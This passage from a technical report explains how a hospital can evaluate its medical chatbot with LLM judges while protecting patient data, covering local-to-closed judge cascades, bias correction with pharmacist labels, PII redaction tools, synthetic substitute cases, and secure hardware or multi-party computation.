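| Qwen3.5-27B | 55% | +0.3 | 20% | −0.4 |
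| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 76% | +2.8 | 34% | −6.7 |

The Qwen judges preserved accuracy but sent most of the hard pairs to the closed judge. Skywork judged far more pairs locally, but too many of its high-confidence verdicts on JudgeBench were wrong.

Newer open-weight decision models may do better. Li and colleagues found six that were about as accurate as Jev and that each run on a single large GPU. The best known, the Decider from the AI search company Perplexity, scored 89.0% to Jev's 88.3%. Li and colleagues haven't tested these models in their cascade, but Rao and Callison-Burch used the Decider as the first stage of one, through Perplexity's API. On six of nine sets, that cascade matched the best language model for less than half its cost. The Decider's weights are free to download, so a hospital could run the same first stage in-house.

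Even with a local first judge, every escalated conversation is sent to the closed model's provider. If 30% of a million conversations a month are escalated, the provider receives 300,000 a month, 15 times the 20,000 in the training set for a local judge. The same contracts have to cover these conversations.

The escalated conversations may also be the most sensitive ones. Suppose 5% of the hospital's patients have a rare condition, and the local judge is uncertain about 80% of their conversations but only 27% of the others. It escalates about 30% of all conversations to the closed judge, and 13% of those come from patients with a rare condition. These patients are also the easiest to identify, because few people share their details. None of these studies measured whether uncertain cases are more sensitive than average, so the hospital should review a sample of them before it turns on the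 cascade.

A grading program can avoid sending sensitive cases to the provider by checking whether a case is sensitive before checking how confident the local judge is. It could then send uncertain but sensitive cases to a larger open-weight model in-house, or to a pharmacist. Some consumer products already split work between local and cloud models. The Decoder's *Perplexity announces hybrid AI system that decides what runs locally* describes an assistant that keeps health information and financial documents on the user's computer and sends demanding tasks to cloud models. Another Perplexity product, which runs on the user's own GPU, asks for permission before it contacts the cloud, according to Gizmodo's *Perplexity Launches Local AI Model That Will Run on Your GPU*.

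### Correcting a local judge with human labels

If the hospital only needs to know how often its chatbot gives acceptable answers, it doesn't need a closed judge for the difficult cases. It can measure the local judge's average error on a small sample and subtract it from the judge's overall estimate.

Suppose the local judge passes 70% of 10,000 answers. The pharmacists grade a random 200 of them and pass 66%, while the judge passes 72% of the same 200. The judge is therefore 6 points too generous, and the corrected pass rate is

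70% + (66% − 72%) = 64%

Statisticians call this a difference estimator, and machine-learning researchers use it under the name prediction-powered inference. Its uncertainty depends on how often the judge and the pharmacists disagree. A gap of 6 points in 200 answers means that the judge passed 12 more than the pharmacists did. It might have passed 20 that they failed and failed 8 that they passed, for 28 disagreements in total. Score each answer 1 if only the pharmacists passed it, −1 if only the judge did, and 0 if they agreed. The variance of these scores is 28/200 − 0.06², or about 0.136. The variance of the judge's own verdicts is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so the 95% margin of error is

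1.96 × √(0.21 / 10,000 + 0.136 / 200) = 0.052

The pass rate is therefore 64%, give or take 5.2 points. Almost all of that uncertainty comes from having only 200 labels, and grading another 10,000 answers with the judge would barely reduce it. With 800 labels, the margin would fall to about 2.7 points.

The pharmacists' labels alone would give an estimate of 66%, with a margin of error of 6.6 points. The table shows how much the judge adds if the 6-point gap stays the same.

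| Disagreements in 200 answers | Margin of error with the judge | Margin with the labels alone |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 3.7 points | 6.6 points |
| 28 | 5.2 points | 6.6 points |
| 70 | 8.2 points | 6.6 points |

With 28 disagreements, using the judge improves the estimate about as much as 120 extra labels would, and those labels would cost $240 at $2 each. With 70 disagreements, using the judge makes the estimate worse. The usual remedy is to apply only part of the adjustment. The corrected rate is 66% + λ(70% − 72%), where λ = 1 applies the full adjustment. If the labelled sample shows that the judge is unreliable, the hospital can choose a λ closer to 0 to reduce the judge's influence.

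The correction works only if the 200 answers are a random sample of the 10,000 and the judge stays the same. The hospital also has to label a separate sample for each chatbot, because the judge's error can differ between them. Suppose the judge passes 70% of chatbot A's answers and 68% of chatbot B's, but overstates A's pass rate by 6 points and understates B's by 1. The corrected rates are 64% and 69%, so the judge had ranked the chatbots in the wrong order.

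No conversation leaves the hospital in this arrangement. As with the corrected essay marks, though, individual verdicts can still be wrong.

### Removing personal details first

If the hospital needs a closed judge to assess a particular answer, it can remove identifying details before sending the text. The patient's message from the earlier example might become: "I'm [AGE] and you did my [OPERATION] on [DATE]. I take warfarin. Is ibuprofen all right for the pain?" The message still names both drugs, so the judge can detect the dangerous combination.

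The simplest redaction tools search for fixed patterns, such as the shape of an email address. Others use a small language model trained to recognise names, places and dates. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) compared four designs in a program that turns CVs into short profiles. Pattern matching alone caught 88.9% of the personal data and missed every name that wasn't on a list. Presidio, a free tool from Microsoft, and two combined designs caught all of it and left all the business terms in place. The fastest of these three took 13 milliseconds, and the model call that followed took about nine seconds, so redaction added little delay.

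A perfect score on one sample workflow is weak evidence of how well a model will mask patients' messages, which have more misspellings and odd details. In tests on more varied text, models miss some private details. Perplexity's *pplx-pii-masking*, which replaces names, email addresses and phone numbers with labels, has 0.6 billion parameters and is small enough to run almost anywhere. It reached an F1 score of about 95 out of 100 on 47,728 documents, according to Perplexity's *pplx-pii-masking-MLX*. F1 combines the share of private characters that the model found with the share of its deletions that were correct.

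Even a low error rate can leave identifying details in many conversations. If a tool catches 95% of these details and each conversation contains three, about 14% of conversations will still have at least one. At 99%, about 3% will, which is still 9,000 of the 300,000 conversations that the cascade would send out each month.

Tools also remove things they should leave. *CaseFacts* (2026), which presents a set of legal claims for testing fact-checkers, removed private information and then checked whether any remained. A standard name-recognition model flagged about 25% of the claims, but most of the flags were for "The United States" or the names of laws. A language model that checked the claims found a relevant name in only 2.5%. In a hospital, a tool could wrongly flag a drug name. If it deleted "warfarin", a closed judge would see a harmless question about ibuprofen and might pass a dangerous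 answer.

Some details identify a person without naming them. *Need to Know* (2026), a study of rewriting questions before they go to an outside model, distinguishes direct leaks, such as a name or a copied phone number, from information that a reader can infer from the remaining context. "I played the organ at the cathedral until my stroke" contains no name, but many people in the town could identify the speaker. *RedacBench* (2026) found that even the best language models struggle to remove everything sensitive while keeping the text useful. It advises against fully automatic redaction in health care, law and finance.

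#### Whether redaction changes the verdict

The evidence on how much redaction lowers quality is mixed. *Redakto* (2026), a redaction tool from researchers in Germany, left most texts about as useful as before. In *LLM-Redactor* (2026), a small Qwen model answered the same requests with and without personal details, and a judge preferred the answers to the unredacted requests 75% to 80% of the time. The paper calls this loss modest. That seems to understate it, but the tests covered only 20 to 50 requests each, and a preference doesn't show how much better the answers were.

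Both results concern the usefulness of the text, not the effect of redaction on a judge's verdict. *Redacting Personal Data* leaves for later work the question of how placeholders affect a model's output. *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface* (2026) shows that even checking the edited text is difficult. Three language models judged whether edited passages still stated the original facts, with GPT-4.1 named in advance as the main judge. As a control, each judge also had to recognise at least 70% of the facts in the unedited passages. GPT-4.1 failed, so the paper draws no conclusion from the judges. The only judge that passed found no lost facts, but it found language faults, mostly from using "they" for one person. A judge that grades fluency might therefore mark down an answer because of the redaction.

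The hospital can measure how redaction affects verdicts without sending any data out. It can run its local judge on a few hundred conversations, once with the original text and once with the redacted version, and count the verdicts that change. It should also run the originals twice, because some verdicts change between runs on the same text. The closed judge may react differently to placeholders, so the hospital should then compare the closed judge's verdicts on redacted conversations with the pharmacists' verdicts on the originals.

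The tool should replace a detail with the same placeholder each time it appears. If the patient and the chatbot both mention 3 November, for example, writing [DATE 1] in both places lets the judge check whether the chatbot got the date right.

Companies can also add a check that stops sensitive text from leaving their systems. In August 2026, Anthropic released a test version of such a system for Claude Enterprise (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic built an inspection layer that lets enterprises block sensitive data*). Each prompt first goes to the customer's own security server, which allows or denies it. The system covers products such as Claude's chat and coding tools, so a grading program that calls the API probably needs its own filter. Neither blocking nor redaction hides the rubric or the unreleased chatbot's style of answering.

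### Sending invented cases instead

The hospital can go further and send the closed judge no real conversations. A local model reads a real message and writes a new one about an invented person with the same medical problem. The chatbot under test answers the new message on the hospital's machines, and the closed judge grades that answer.

Invented questions work for comparing two versions of the chatbot, since both can answer the same ones. They can't show whether a particular patient got dangerous advice, because the judge never receives the answer that patient was given.

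Rewriting can also fail in ways that deletion doesn't. The grading rules in *Need to Know* penalise rewrites that become too general or drift from the original task, and separately list any sensitive details the rewriting model made up. If "warfarin" becomes "a regular medicine", the rewritten case no longer tests the risk of bleeding. A pharmacist should compare a sample of the originals and rewrites side by side.

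### Secure hardware and cryptography

All these methods hide only part of the text, but two technologies can in principle hide all of it from the company whose model does the grading. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) builds both into a system for testing private models on private test sets.

The more practical option is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor or GPU that even the cloud company running the machine can't read. The hospital encrypts its conversations and the model's owner encrypts the weights, and both can be decrypted only inside the protected area. The model runs there, and only its results leave.

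The other is secure multi-party computation, in which the two sides compute a result together without showing each other their data. To hide the number 7, for example, the hospital can split it into 1,003 and −996 and give the model's owner only one part, which reveals nothing by itself. Each side can add numbers by working on its own parts. To multiply, they must also exchange random-looking messages, and a language model does billions of multiplications for each token.

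Rajore and colleagues compared both with an ordinary run on a machine that everyone trusts. The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B on a test of 5,153 items.

| Method | Seconds per item | Data sent for the whole test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | 0.053 | 26 GB |
| Secure hardware | 0.054 | 26 GB |
| Multi-party computation | 12.3 | 199,000 GB |

Secure hardware slowed the model by about 1%. For BERT, a much smaller and older model, the slowdown was about 17%, but each item took less than two milliseconds. Multi-party computation took 230 times as long as the ordinary run and sent about 39 GB per item. At that rate, the 20,000 comparisons from the earlier cost example would take almost three days. The real time would be much longer, because the timings used 100-token texts, whereas each comparison has 2,000 tokens of input and a 500-token reply.

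Each arrangement still requires some trust.

| Arrangement | Who else can read the conversations | What the hospital has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Closed judge through an API | The provider | Its promises on training, storage and access |
| Evaluation by a third party | The third party | Its honesty and its security |
| Secure hardware | Nobody, if it works as designed | The chip maker and the software in the protected area |
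| Multi-party computation | Nobody | The cryptography, and usually that both sides follow the agreed steps |

The hospital can't use either technology with a closed judge unless the model's owner takes part. The provider would also have to stop reading the prompts or move its misuse monitoring inside the protected area. Moving the monitoring is harder when it compares many requests, as in the system that OpenAI previewed in August. Customer-held storage doesn't hide the prompts from the provider, since its model still processes readable text.

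With an open-weight judge, the hospital can rent a GPU with a confidential mode and load the judge itself, without anyone's permission. Rajore and colleagues used NVIDIA H100s on Microsoft's cloud this way. The cloud company can't read the patients' messages in the GPU's memory, and the judge runs only slightly slower.
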